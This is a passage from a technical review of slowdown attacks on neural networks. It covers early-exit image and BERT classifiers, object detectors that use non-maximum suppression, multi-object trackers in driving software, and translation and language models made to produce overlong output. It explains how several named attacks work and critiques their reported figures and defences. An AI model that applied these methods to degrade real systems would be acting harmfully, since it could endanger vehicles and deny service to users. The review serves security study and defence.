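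The attacker tries to increase the network's work without changing its answer or the time it takes to reach a decision, because a visible delay could reveal the attack. Raptis and Stratigopoulos define that time as the first step at which the running answer agrees with the final one. If the attack meets all three aims, the device still gives correct answers on time, but the network uses battery power up to two and a half times as fast. A tester could detect this by counting synaptic operations, but not by timing the network.

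### How early exits work

An early exit saves time as well as energy. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) attach small extra classifiers to an existing image network at about 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the full computation. Each classifier makes a guess from what the network has computed so far. If the guess is confident enough, the network returns it and skips the remaining layers. This cut the average computation by more than half on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by more than a quarter on a harder set, Tiny ImageNet.

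The invented example below shows a network with ten possible labels and a confidence threshold of 0.90. All three columns start from the same photograph of a dog.

| Share of computation done | Clean photograph | Altered to cause a wrong label | Altered to cause a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | dog, 0.62 | cat, 0.93: stop | dog, 0.24 |
| 30% | dog, 0.95: stop | | dog, 0.21 |
| 45% | | | dog, 0.27 |
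| 60% | | | dog, 0.25 |
| 75% | | | dog, 0.30 |
| 90% | | | dog, 0.28 |
| 100% | | | dog, 0.33: final answer |

Classifying the clean photograph takes 30% of the computation. The wrongly labelled one takes half as much, because the network assigns high confidence to the wrong label. The delayed one takes 3.3 times as much as the clean one, and the network still labels it correctly.

Some networks measure confidence by entropy, which is low when one label has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread out. With ten labels, the entropy is about 0.31 if one label has a probability of 0.95 and the other nine share the rest evenly. It reaches its maximum of 2.30 when each label has a probability of 0.10. Under either rule, an attacker who wants to slow the network down tries to keep the probabilities spread out.

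The patience rule ignores confidence and stops the network after a set number of consecutive agreements between neighbouring exits. In the last column of the table, every exit predicts "dog", so a network that waits for two agreements would stop at the third exit, after 45% of the computation. It could not have stopped sooner on the clean photograph, so the attack would not delay it. To delay this network, the attacker has to make neighbouring exits disagree, for example with predictions that alternate between "dog" and "cat".

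### DeepSloth

The attack by Hong and colleagues on early-exit image classifiers, which they call DeepSloth, pushes every exit towards an even spread. The attacker looks for a change *v* to the image *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ *L*(*Fᵢ*(*x* + *v*), *u*), with no pixel value changing by more than 0.03

*Fᵢ* is the set of label probabilities at exit *i*, *u* gives every label the same probability, and *L* is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when *Fᵢ* matches *u*. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a change of 0.03 is hard to see. The attacker needs the network's internal values to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, and then changes the pixels in small steps.

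Hong and colleagues report the result as the exit score described earlier, which runs from 0 (no exits used) to nearly 1. The score is the area under a curve that shows what share of the images has left the network by each point in the computation. If every image left after 23% of the computation, the curve would be at 0 up to that point and at 1 from there on, so the area would be 0.77. This means that 1 minus the score is roughly the average share of the computation that the network performs. The table uses this conversion for three networks on two sets of images, with exits set so that each network loses at most 5% of its accuracy.

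| Network and images | Average computation, clean | Average computation, attacked | Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 11% | 94% | 8.5 | 85% → 17% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 17% | 99% | 5.8 | 87% → 12% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 23% | 99% | 4.3 | 88% → 13% |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 36% | 94% | 2.6 | 55% → 7% |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 58% | 98% | 1.7 | 57% → 6% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 61% | 100% | 1.6 | 57% → 2% |

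The attack forces the network to do nearly all of its computation in every row, but the factor by which computation increases ranges from 1.6 to 8.5. This factor can't exceed 100% divided by the clean figure, so the networks that save the most computation on clean inputs look the most vulnerable. An attack that raises VGG-16's computation from 61% to 100% defeats its early exits as thoroughly as one that raises it from 23% to 99%.

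The same limit applies when MSDNet is split between a small device and the cloud. The attack raises average inference time to about 11 milliseconds on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. That is 22 times the clean average on CIFAR-10 (0.5 milliseconds) but only 1.5 times the clean average on Tiny ImageNet (7.4 milliseconds), where most clean images already went to the cloud.

The paper's summary says that the attack amplifies latency by 1.5–5 times. Gu and colleagues explain that this figure compares the victim's extra delay with the time the attacker spends altering each image, about 2 milliseconds. Using rounded figures, an increase from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds gives a ratio of 3.6 ÷ 2 = 1.8, and an increase from 0.5 to 11 milliseconds gives 10.5 ÷ 2 = 5.3. This is a reasonable measure of whether the attack is worth the attacker's effort, but a reader could easily mistake it for the slowdown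 that users experience.

Without the cloud, the attack is inefficient. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that altering an image takes more computation than classifying it, so an attacker who alters every image uses more computation than the victim. They therefore also looked for a single alteration that works on any image. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, it raised the average computation from 23% to 38%, and using a separate alteration for each category raised it to 53%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, lowering the exit score by at most 3%.

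An attacker without access to the network also does worse. Hong and colleagues altered images using a stand-in network trained on CIFAR-100, then sent them to the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16. Its computation rose from 23% to 37%, a factor of 1.6, compared with 4.3 for an attacker with access. Networks without exits can be vulnerable too. SkipNet saves computation by skipping blocks in the middle of the network, and in another test altered images reduced its savings from about 50% to 32%.

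The standard defence against adversarial images is to include them in training. With two versions of this training, VGG-16 performed about 67% of its computation under attack instead of 99%. But it also performed 39–47% on clean images instead of 23%, and its accuracy on them fell from 89% to 72%. The ratio of computation under attack to computation on clean images dropped from 4.3 to between 1.4 and 1.7, which overstates the benefit because part of the drop came from the network becoming slower on clean images.

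DeepSloth lowers accuracy in all six rows of the table, although that isn't its purpose. The link between slow and wrong answers from these early-exit networks comes from the attack's choice of target. The version that favours the correct label leaves VGG-16 81% accurate, while one that favours a wrong label leaves it 4% accurate, and both make it run almost every layer.

### Do attacks on accuracy also delay the exits?

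Most attackers who alter an image or a sentence want a wrong answer and don't care how long the model takes. If their inputs also slowed early-exit networks, a tester could use the delay as a warning that the answer might be wrong.

Ordinary mistakes give some reason to expect this. Kaya and colleagues found that a network's exits disagreed with each other much more on natural photographs when the final answer was wrong. Disagreement also tends to come with low confidence, which keeps the image from exiting early. But extra computation can also cause mistakes. In up to half of the errors on natural images, an exit had the right answer and later layers changed it. Kaya and colleagues also tested a network that had been secretly trained to misread images with a certain mark. Letting it stop early raised its accuracy on marked images from 12% to 84%.

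Deliberately altered images often have the reverse effect. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the misclassification attack that made VGG-16 exit earlier affected ResNet-56 even more strongly. The attack, a version of a standard method called PGD, changes the pixels in many small steps to push all the exits towards wrong labels. ResNet-56's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87% to 1%, and its average computation fell from 48% to 18%, as in the middle column of the dog example.

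The slowdown from the simplest version of PGD, which targets only the final answer, is less certain. VGG-16's exit score under this attack is 0.55 in one comparison and 0.79 in another, while its score on clean images is 0.77. A score of 0.55 would mean that the attack roughly doubled the computation, while 0.79 would mean that it changed almost nothing. The second figure fits better with Hong and colleagues' conclusion that such attacks cause no meaningful loss of efficiency.

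Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, reached a similar conclusion from more mixed results. They made adversarial images for ordinary networks and ran them through early-exit versions of the same networks. On CIFAR-100, more than 45% of the images from a one-step attack called FGSM left the network more than one exit later than the originals. Haque and Yang still judge the loss of efficiency insignificant because leaving two or three exits later adds little computation, though how much it adds depends on the number and spacing of the exits. They also found that FGSM delayed exits more than PGD did on average, and that the images with the lowest confidence caused the longest delays.

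Studies of text classifiers seem to disagree about whether attacks on accuracy also slow early-exit models. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) reports that existing attacks on accuracy don't significantly slow early-exit versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify sentences. *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same, and adds that such attacks sometimes make the models faster. A survey by Gu and colleagues cites a contrary result from *Understanding, Uncovering, and Mitigating the Causes of Inference Slowdown for Language Models* (Varma, Numanoğlu and colleagues, 2024). According to the survey, three ordinary attacks on accuracy (TextFooler, PWWS and BAE) did slow early-exit BERT models as a side effect, because the models' confidence rose and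 fell from layer to layer.

The results behind the two denials are more mixed than their wording suggests. The table below starts with the PGD attack on images for comparison, then covers TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. The computation figures in the first four rows come from exit scores. Those in the last two come from reported speedups, where a speedup of 2.4, for example, means the model ran 1/2.4 = 42% of its layers.

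| Source | Model and task | How it exits | Average computation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | confidence | 48% → 18% | −63% |
| Coalson and colleagues | DeeBERT, QNLI | entropy | 65% → 67% | +3% |
| Coalson and colleagues | PABEE, QNLI | patience | 69% → 82% | +19% |
| Coalson and colleagues | PastFuture, QNLI | combines all exits, including estimates of later ones | 50% → 81% | +62% |
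| Chen and colleagues | DeeBERT, QNLI | entropy | 60% → 71% | +18% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeeBERT, SST-2 | entropy | 42% → 55% | +31% |

Coalson and colleagues play down such slowdowns, though an increase of 62% isn't small. They were comparing them with the effect of their own attack, WAFFLE, which picks words that spread out the probabilities at every exit. In one of their examples, changing "He" to "Her" takes a sentence past all 11 early exits. WAFFLE raised DeeBERT's computation on QNLI from 65% to 90%, while TextFooler barely changed it. But that is a relative increase of 38%, less than TextFooler caused in PastFuture, even though TextFooler isn't designed to slow models down.

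Chen and colleagues also compare ordinary attacks with their own, which is designed to slow the model down. On SST-2, their attack made DeeBERT run about 10.9 of its 12 layers on average, compared with 6.6 under TextFooler and 5.0 on clean reviews. The increase from 5.0 to 6.6 is small by comparison, but it might matter to someone whose servers were sized for 5.0. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a slowdown. From similar measurements, Varma and colleagues could report a slowdown while the other two teams could report no significant one.

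The exit rule may explain some of the rest. Coalson and colleagues found that TextFooler affected the entropy rule least and PastFuture most. A patience counter would restart each time the answer flipped between layers, which fits Varma and colleagues' explanation. But DeeBERT ran on BERT while the other two ran on ALBERT, a related model, so the exit rule wasn't the only difference. And Chen and colleagues, who tried both the entropy rule and the patience rule on BERT, report that ordinary attacks did little harm under either.

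The difference between images and text probably has more to do with where each attack stops. PGD runs for a fixed number of steps, so it can push an image far into the wrong category, where the network is confident. TextFooler stops as soon as the answer changes, so it tends to leave the sentence close to the border between two answers, where confidence is low. Haque and Yang's results fit this explanation, since the slow images were the ones with low confidence. None of these studies tested the idea directly. One test would be to let TextFooler continue after the answer changes and see whether the model speeds up again.

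Even when attacks on accuracy delay a model's answers, the delay is a poor way to detect them. Chen and colleagues counted how often DeeBERT ran at least 11 of its 12 layers. On SST-2, it did so for 3% of clean reviews and 15% of those altered by TextFooler, so flagging every review that reached layer 11 would miss about 85% of the altered ones. On MRPC, a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, it did so for 48% of the altered pairs but also for 20% of the clean ones. For ResNet-56 under PGD, unusually early answers would be a better sign of an attack than late ones.

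## Object detectors and trackers: too many candidate objects

An object detector draws a box around every car, person or sign it finds in a picture. An attacker can slow a detector down by making it find objects that aren't there, because non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes longer when it receives more boxes.

### Removing duplicate boxes

For a picture of 640×640 pixels, the popular detector YOLOv5 always outputs 25,200 boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence score. Up to this point the computation is the same for every picture. NMS then reduces the boxes to about one per object. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, a different team from the one that attacked DeeBERT, divide NMS into four steps:

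1. Discard every box whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.25.
2. Sort the remaining boxes, called candidates, by confidence.
3. Calculate how much each pair of candidates overlaps, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
4. Keep the most confident candidate and remove all those that overlap it by more than a set amount, such as 0.45. Repeat with the next most confident candidate until none remain.

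On an ordinary photograph, the confidence threshold removes nearly all the boxes, often leaving only a few dozen candidates. The attacker alters the pixels so that thousands of boxes in the sky, road or other background also pass the threshold.

Comparing candidates in pairs takes a lot of computation, because *n* candidates form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If a picture shows two cars and each has three candidates, NMS compares 15 pairs. Adding six false candidates doubles the number of candidates to 12 and raises the number of pairs to 66, more than four times as many. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, and 20,000 form about 200 million.

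Chen and colleagues describe NMS time as constant up to some number of candidates, which depends on the hardware, and roughly quadratic beyond it. The time is flat at first because a GPU makes many comparisons at once and fixed overhead takes most of the time when there are few candidates. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, one attacked image with 4,098 candidates took 18.7 milliseconds, barely more than the 16.4 milliseconds for a typical unattacked image. Another attacked image, with 24,000 candidates, took 218 milliseconds.

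An attack can therefore add many false objects without causing a noticeable delay. Daedalus, an older attack meant to ruin a detector's accuracy, shrinks the boxes so they don't overlap and NMS can't remove them. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, it produced about 1,500 candidates and reduced the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, to almost zero. If 4,098 candidates hardly slow a Jetson, 1,500 probably wouldn't show up in a timing test.

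### From more candidates to longer delays

Chen and colleagues' attack, Overload, raises the confidence of as many boxes as possible and concentrates on parts of the image that don't have many yet. Earlier attacks also tried to keep the false boxes from overlapping, so that more would survive NMS. In tests with artificial boxes, preventing overlap only about doubled the time, while adding more boxes increased it up to twentyfold.

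On the Jetson NX, Overload raised the median time for YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds. Over 1,000 images run in sequence, the average rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds, the tenfold slowdown that the paper reports, and the frame rate fell from 43.5 to 4.3 frames per second. With only one image in four attacked, the average was still 81 milliseconds.

In the single-image test, inference time completely separated attacked images from ordinary ones. The slowest ordinary image took 16.9 milliseconds, and the fastest attacked one took 18.7. The test conditions made this easier, because the ordinary photographs produced few candidate objects and the attacker wasn't trying to keep the delay small.

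Even so, the number of candidates didn't predict the delay precisely. One attacked image had 23,112 candidates and took 122 milliseconds, while another had 4% more candidates and took 78% longer. A tester who counts candidates should also time the detector.

The attack also reduced the detector's average precision to below 0.001, because every false box that survives NMS is an error in the output. *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2026) describes Groundswell, an attack designed to avoid this loss of accuracy. Groundswell adds one fixed pattern to every image and can leave a band across the middle untouched, because most objects in driving footage appear there. The researchers suggest that an attacker could stick the pattern on a camera lens, but they tested it only by altering digital images. The table gives their results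 for YOLOv5s on an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop GPU.

| Groundswell setting | Candidates | NMS time | Total time | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| Most aggressive | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18% |
| Intermediate | 17,300 | 23.8 ms | 38.4 ms | 38% |
| Most cautious | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64% |

At the most aggressive setting the number of candidates rose 188-fold, which means about 36,000 times as many pairs. NMS took only 18 times as long, and the whole detector only 2.7 times as long. NMS normally accounts for 11% of the total, so the end-to-end formula predicts a slowdown of about 2.9, close to the measured one. (The paper's text speaks of a more than 300-fold rise in candidates and about 250% more time, but its table gives 188-fold and 172%.)

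Xia and colleagues adopt a limit of 30 milliseconds for highly automated vehicles. Only the two stronger attack settings exceed it, so the attacker can't make this detector late without also making it lose more than 60% of its original detections. Losing that many detections endangers the car even if the detector finishes on time.

### The same attack on other machines

Xia and colleagues also ran Overload on their own hardware, which makes it possible to follow one attack across several machines and detectors:

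| Device | Detector | Normal time | Under Overload | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | YOLOv5s | 23 ms | 230 ms | 10× | Chen and colleagues |
| GTX 1080 Ti | YOLOv5s | 11 ms | 62 ms | 5.6× | Chen and colleagues |
| A10 | YOLOv5s | 14 ms | 52 ms | 3.7× | Chen and colleagues |
| A100 | YOLOv5s | 16 ms | 54 ms | 3.4× | Chen and colleagues |
| RTX 3090 | YOLOv5s | 15.2 ms | 31.0 ms | 2.0× | Xia and colleagues |
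| RTX 3090 | YOLOv8s | 12.8 ms | 18.3 ms | 1.4× | Xia and colleagues |
| RTX 3090 | YOLOv11s | 15.3 ms | 20.1 ms | 1.3× | Xia and colleagues |

The RTX 3090 figures probably understate how much Overload can slow a detector, because Xia and colleagues turned it into a single pattern for all images, while the original computes a new alteration for each one. But Groundswell also had less effect on the newer detectors than on YOLOv5s, slowing them only about 1.4-fold. The newer versions produce fewer boxes to begin with. Under Overload, YOLOv8s passed 7,200 candidates to the comparison stage and YOLOv5s passed 15,400, so YOLOv8s had less than a quarter as many pairs to compare.

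A more powerful GPU helps, but the bottleneck depends on the hardware. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, found that calculating overlaps is the bottleneck on Jetson computers, which have few processing cores. On desktop GPUs, it is mostly moving data between the GPU and the main processor. They also express a detector's tolerance as the number of candidates it can handle in the time available. A camera at 30 frames per second allows 33.3 milliseconds per frame, and NMS can use whatever time the neural network leaves. A tester who knows the candidate limit for a machine can check whether an attack reaches it, instead of relying on a slowdown measured on different hardware.

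### EVADE: an independent test

*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis et al., 2025) uses the EVADE test framework to check whether such attacks work outside the original experiments. It concludes that NMS latency attacks in their current form are "just fantasy".

According to a survey by Gu and colleagues, EVADE covers all four NMS attacks with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a refinement of Phantom Sponges. It includes 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three file formats for deploying them, three image sets and three defences. It also includes models that use 8-bit numbers, a common way to make a network smaller and faster. In all, Monteuuis and colleagues generated 114 sets of attacked images.

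The attacks transferred poorly. Images made for one YOLO model didn't work on another version, or even on a larger or smaller model of the same version. Phantom Sponges and its refinement each use one fixed pattern for all images, and these patterns stopped working on images from a different collection, even when both collections showed road traffic. The attacks still worked after a change of file format, and Overload also worked after the switch to 8-bit numbers.

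This is less reassuring if the attacker can get the exact model. Xia and colleagues point out that many developers use detectors whose weights anyone can download, so the attacker can use the same file. A company that trains its own detector is safer, at least until someone obtains a copy.

EVADE's conclusion about hardware comes from a calculation. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on each platform with artificial sets of boxes, then worked out how many candidates an attack would need to exceed a time limit. They found that when NMS runs on a GPU, no attack on these models can supply enough candidates to exceed limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds, because YOLOv5 passes at most about 25,000 candidates to NMS and YOLOv8 at most about 8,000. When NMS runs on an ordinary processor, an attack can raise its running time to two seconds with YOLOv5, but to less than half a second with YOLOv8.

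Those limits are generous compared with the 30 milliseconds that Xia and colleagues use. Groundswell's 41 milliseconds counts as a failure under the 30-millisecond limit but is harmless under the longer ones. Gu and colleagues note that no single deadline suits all automated vehicles, because the right one depends on speed, braking distance and the control software. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second covers about 1 metre in 30 milliseconds and 15 metres in 500.

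The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the 230 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured on the Jetson NX, which is well above the lower end of EVADE's range. Different software or settings may explain the gap. Gu and colleagues complain that the original attack papers left out several very important details, including the confidence threshold, the limit on candidates and the version of NMS.

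Their main criticism concerns EVADE's headline defence, which lowers max_det, the maximum number of boxes the detector returns, from 300 to 10. Under the four attacks, this reduced the number of boxes left after NMS from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 boxes on harmless images. But max_det caps only the results leaving NMS, so the count can't exceed 10 however long the comparisons took, and a lower count doesn't show that NMS took less time.

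Wang and colleagues trained detectors on attacked images to produce fewer false objects, instead of capping the candidates that enter NMS. On a Jetson Orin NX, this training raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 per second.

EVADE shows that a detector's slowdown factor can vary. Gu and colleagues treat it as a property of the attack, model and configuration together, and the Overload figures are most naturally read the same way. The claim that "YOLOv5 is vulnerable to latency attacks" is too vague to test, but another team can check a claim about Overload attacking YOLOv5s on a Jetson NX with stated settings.

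### Trackers and false objects that persist

A self-driving car also has to know which box in this frame shows the same cyclist as a box in the previous frame, or it can't estimate where the cyclist is going. That is the job of a tracker, which keeps a record, called a track, for each object. Many trackers repeat the same procedure for every frame:

- They predict where each tracked object should be by now, often by assuming that it kept moving at the same speed.
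- They compare every track with every new detection and match those that fit best.
- They update the matched tracks, start new ones for unmatched detections and keep unmatched tracks for a while in case the object reappears.

Matching 10 tracks with 10 detections takes 100 comparisons. Adding 40 false detections raises this to 500, and the time needed to find the best overall match can grow even faster, up to the cube of the number of tracks or detections, whichever is larger. A limit such as max_det helps because it restricts how many detections reach the tracker in each frame.

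However, the limit doesn't stop tracks from accumulating. Suppose a detector returns at most 100 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames. In each frame, the attacker makes 100 false objects appear where they match no existing track. If each false object starts a track at once, the second frame requires 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons. After 30 frames there can be 3,000 tracks, and the next 100 detections require 300,000 comparisons. Real trackers often wait until an object has appeared in several frames before confirming its track, which slows this growth.

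*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that shows false objects in one region for long enough to create tracks, moves on to the next region, and returns to each region just before its tracks expire. The false tracks accumulate because trackers keep lost tracks for a while, so that a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van doesn't become a new person on the other side. Keeping lost tracks also protects a tracker against brief detection errors. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack on detection might need to succeed more than 98% of the time to change the tracker's output.

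Ma and colleagues tested four combinations of detector and tracker on two sets of videos and three GPUs. On average, SlowTrack slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 453.8 and the whole pipeline by a factor of 28.4. (They calculate the added time divided by the normal time, so the attacked pipeline took 29.4 times as long in total.)

The results for FairMOT, a combined detector and tracker, on one set of videos raise the tracking average considerably. They range from about 1,600 to 2,600, while the median of all 24 results is about 236. As in Groundswell, the slowdown is smaller for the whole pipeline than for the tracking stage because the tracker normally takes little of the total time. Dividing FairMOT's pipeline slowdown by its tracking slowdown on one GPU suggests a share of about 2%. The same calculation gives 36% for another tracker, BoT-SORT, so a much smaller tracking slowdown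 had nearly as large an effect on the pipeline.

With YOLOv5 and a simple tracker called SORT on an RTX 2080 Ti, the attack raised the average time per frame from about 21 milliseconds (calculated from the reported ratio) to 1,082. Overload, which attacks only the detector, raised it to 411 milliseconds on the same system. BoT-SORT had the smallest tracking slowdown of the four but the longest delay, 4.1 seconds, because it was already slow without the attack.

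Ma and colleagues tested how such delays affect a car by adding them to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and in the other the car reached a junction with stop signs. With the delays from SlowTrack the car crashed in 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for the two older attacks and none without an attack. (The paper's introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack, but its results average 95%.) Each combination had ten runs per scenario. The experiment shows that very late perception causes crashes in these situations, but not that an attacker could cause the delay on a real road, because the attack requires full knowledge of the detector and, in the main tests, direct changes to the video.

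Gu and colleagues also report a later measurement of SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful relative of the Jetson NX, using the ByteTrack tracker. The average number of stored tracks rose from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, roughly 43-fold. This attack, too, made the output inaccurate as well as late, with a standard tracking accuracy score falling from 57 to 1.

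The right test input for a tracker is a video, because the time it takes to process a frame depends on the frames before it. Once the tracker is full of false tracks, even a harmless frame can be slow. A tester who sends one attacked image at a time, and resets the tracker in between, would miss most of the slowdown.

### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors don't need NMS because they are trained to produce a single box per object. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 always evaluate 8,400 possible boxes and RT-DETR always evaluates 300, and none of them compares the boxes with each other afterwards. False objects can't slow down these detectors, so they would pass a timing test.

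In *TrackFlood*, which has the same lead author as the survey, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested how attacking a detector affects the tracker that uses its output. Their attack raises the confidence of many boxes and spreads them apart so that they become separate tracks. They computed one fixed pattern for each detector in advance and applied it to driving videos on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' running time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times normal in every test.

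The trackers did slow down. The table shows the combined time of YOLOv10 and five versions of the tracker, with a deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame. The weaker attack changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to see, and the stronger one by at most 32.

| Tracker behind YOLOv10 | Slowdown, 8 steps | Late frames | Slowdown, 32 steps | Late frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
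| ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| DeepOCSORT | 2.12× | 0% | 13.15× | 100% |
| BoT-SORT, with motion correction | 1.14× | 12% | 3.30× | 100% |
| BoT-SORT, without motion correction | 1.57× | 0% | 8.21× | 95% |

At the weaker level, only BoT-SORT has late frames, even though it has the smallest slowdown. It can correct for camera movement, which takes a long time on every frame, with or without an attack. This makes the slowdown ratio small but leaves hardly any time to spare. The attack didn't cause most of the late frames, since 7% of frames were already late under a still weaker attack that had almost no effect on the average time.

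The hard-to-see attack slowed the other trackers but did not make them miss deadlines. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues distinguish this attack from the stronger one, which they call a stress test. They ran the detector and the tracker one after the other. If the two run in parallel, the frame rate depends on the slower one, so slowing the tracker reduces the frame rate only once the tracker takes longer than the detector.

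The attack was more effective on crowded scenes. RT-DETR reports more objects than the other detectors on a busy street, and in one set of runs the attack raised its average from 23 to 65 per frame and more than doubled the tracker's time. RT-DETR was comparatively hard to flood on sparse scenes, so its limit of 300 boxes protects it only in some scenes. Results varied even with the same detector, tracker and attack strength. Across four sets of measurements, the attack slowed RT-DETR with ByteTrack by a factor of 1.05 to 1.22, depending partly on which frames the team used and how well the attack pattern had turned out.

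A timing test of the detector alone would have found no problem in any of these systems, even those in which every frame was late. In earlier detectors, the problem was mainly in NMS, where testers knew to look for it. In systems without NMS, the tracker is the first stage whose work depends on the number of objects, and a car may have later stages that also depend on it, such as one that predicts where each object will go.

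Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues also tried capping the number of detections passed from the detector to the tracker. A cap of 10 detections per frame from RT-DETR reduced the slowdown under the weaker attack from 1.08 to 1.01, but it also discarded 58% of the detections on harmless frames. The cap doesn't completely bound the tracker's work, because false tracks can still accumulate over many frames. A separate defence called TrackShield addresses this problem inside the tracker.

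## Language models: output length as the source of delay

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so an attacker who can lengthen the answer can also delay it. The reported size of the delay often depends on the operator's settings and on the length of a normal answer.

### How the time adds up

A language model generates text by repeating a loop in which it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. Generation stops when the model picks the end-of-sequence token or when the text reaches a length limit set in the configuration.

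Tokens in the prompt take much less time than tokens in the answer. As Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, explain, a model can process a whole prompt in one pass, but each new token requires a pass of its own. Suppose a model processes 2,500 prompt tokens per second and takes 20 milliseconds to generate each token of its answer:

| Prompt | Answer | Processing the prompt | Generating the answer | Total |
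|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 100 tokens | 0.2 s | 2 s | 2.2 s |
| 500 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 0.2 s | 80 s | 80.2 s |
| 5,000 tokens | 100 tokens | 2 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| 5,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 2 s | 80 s | 82 s |

With the short prompt, an answer 40 times as long multiplies the inference time by about 36. With the long prompt, it multiplies the time by only about 20, because processing the prompt already takes up half of the normal time.

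Each step also gets slower as the text grows. Servers store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, so the model doesn't recalculate them, but it still reads them from memory at every step. Suppose every 1,000 tokens of earlier text add 1 millisecond to a step. During a 4,000-token answer to the 500-token prompt, the earlier text averages 2,500 tokens, so generation takes 90 seconds instead of 80. In theory, the total grows with the square of the length. But for the two models that Dong and colleagues checked, the computation grew almost in proportion to output length, because looking back over earlier text was a small part of it.

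Most servers generate answers for several users at once. A long answer occupies a place in the batch, and memory for its cache, while other requests wait. Dong and colleagues model this delay by assuming that the time to clear a set of requests is proportional to the total number of tokens. If 100 requests produce 200 tokens each, the total is 20,000. If five of them come from an attacker and produce 4,000 tokens each, the total is 39,000. The attacker's requests then account for more than half of the tokens, and under this model the server takes almost twice as long to clear the set.

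Dong and colleagues also tested this on a cloud service rented for the purpose. One malicious user among ten, or five among a hundred, was enough to make other users wait considerably longer. The harmless requests took no longer to run once started, so the whole increase came from queueing.

How much delay longer outputs cause depends on how the server schedules its work. Gu and colleagues cite *Fill and Squeeze*, in which longer outputs alone did less harm than attacks aimed at the scheduler and the cache. They also describe DrainCode, an attack on code generation that made outputs 3 to 10 times as long but increased latency by only 85%.

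### Early attacks on translation models

The first two studies of this kind attacked translation models from 2022 or earlier, and their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues found that inputs they had crafted, called sponge examples, raised the energy use and running time of language models about 30-fold. GPU time rose 23- to 26-fold for three translation models but only about fourfold for another, which translated English into French.

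Models that only classify text don't generate long outputs. On two classification tasks, sponge examples raised GPU time by at most 30%. On a third they raised it by up to 21 times, but random strings also slowed that task tenfold. A slow response to gibberish therefore doesn't show that an attacker found a special weakness.

The attack on Microsoft's Azure translator raised its response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The translations were thousands of characters long, from inputs of 50 characters. Longer output explains only part of the 6,000-fold increase, because even 5,000 characters is about 100 times the length of the input. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that Azure was storing answers to earlier requests. This could explain the fast baseline if some of the ordinary inputs had stored answers.

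In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) made small changes to ordinary sentences to delay the end-of-sequence signal. In one example, an extra letter in a German word raised the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. Across three translation systems, they report that changing one character or token raised CPU latency by 85% to 3,153%. That range leaves out some smaller effects in their results, such as a 27% increase for one system when a character was changed.

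They also checked the settings of 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 set the maximum output length at 500 to 600 tokens. Normal translations are much shorter. In a large collection of United Nations documents, the median length ranged from 24 to 42 tokens across the five language pairs they list.

An output limit of 200 tokens would not have cut off any translation in the five language pairs, since the longest has 180 tokens, and it would allow an attacker less than half as many tokens as a limit of 500. Chen and colleagues argue that a low limit is impractical, because a limit of 42 tokens would cut off about half of the translations from Chinese into Russian. A limit of 200 might still be too low for users who paste in whole paragraphs.

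### How the length limit changes the score

Dong and colleagues' attack, Engorgio, produces short prompts that make the end-of-sequence signal unlikely throughout the answer. To create these prompts, the attacker needs a copy of the model or of a closely related one. Dong and colleagues tested Engorgio on 13 open models released between 2019 and 2023, and reported outputs roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal.

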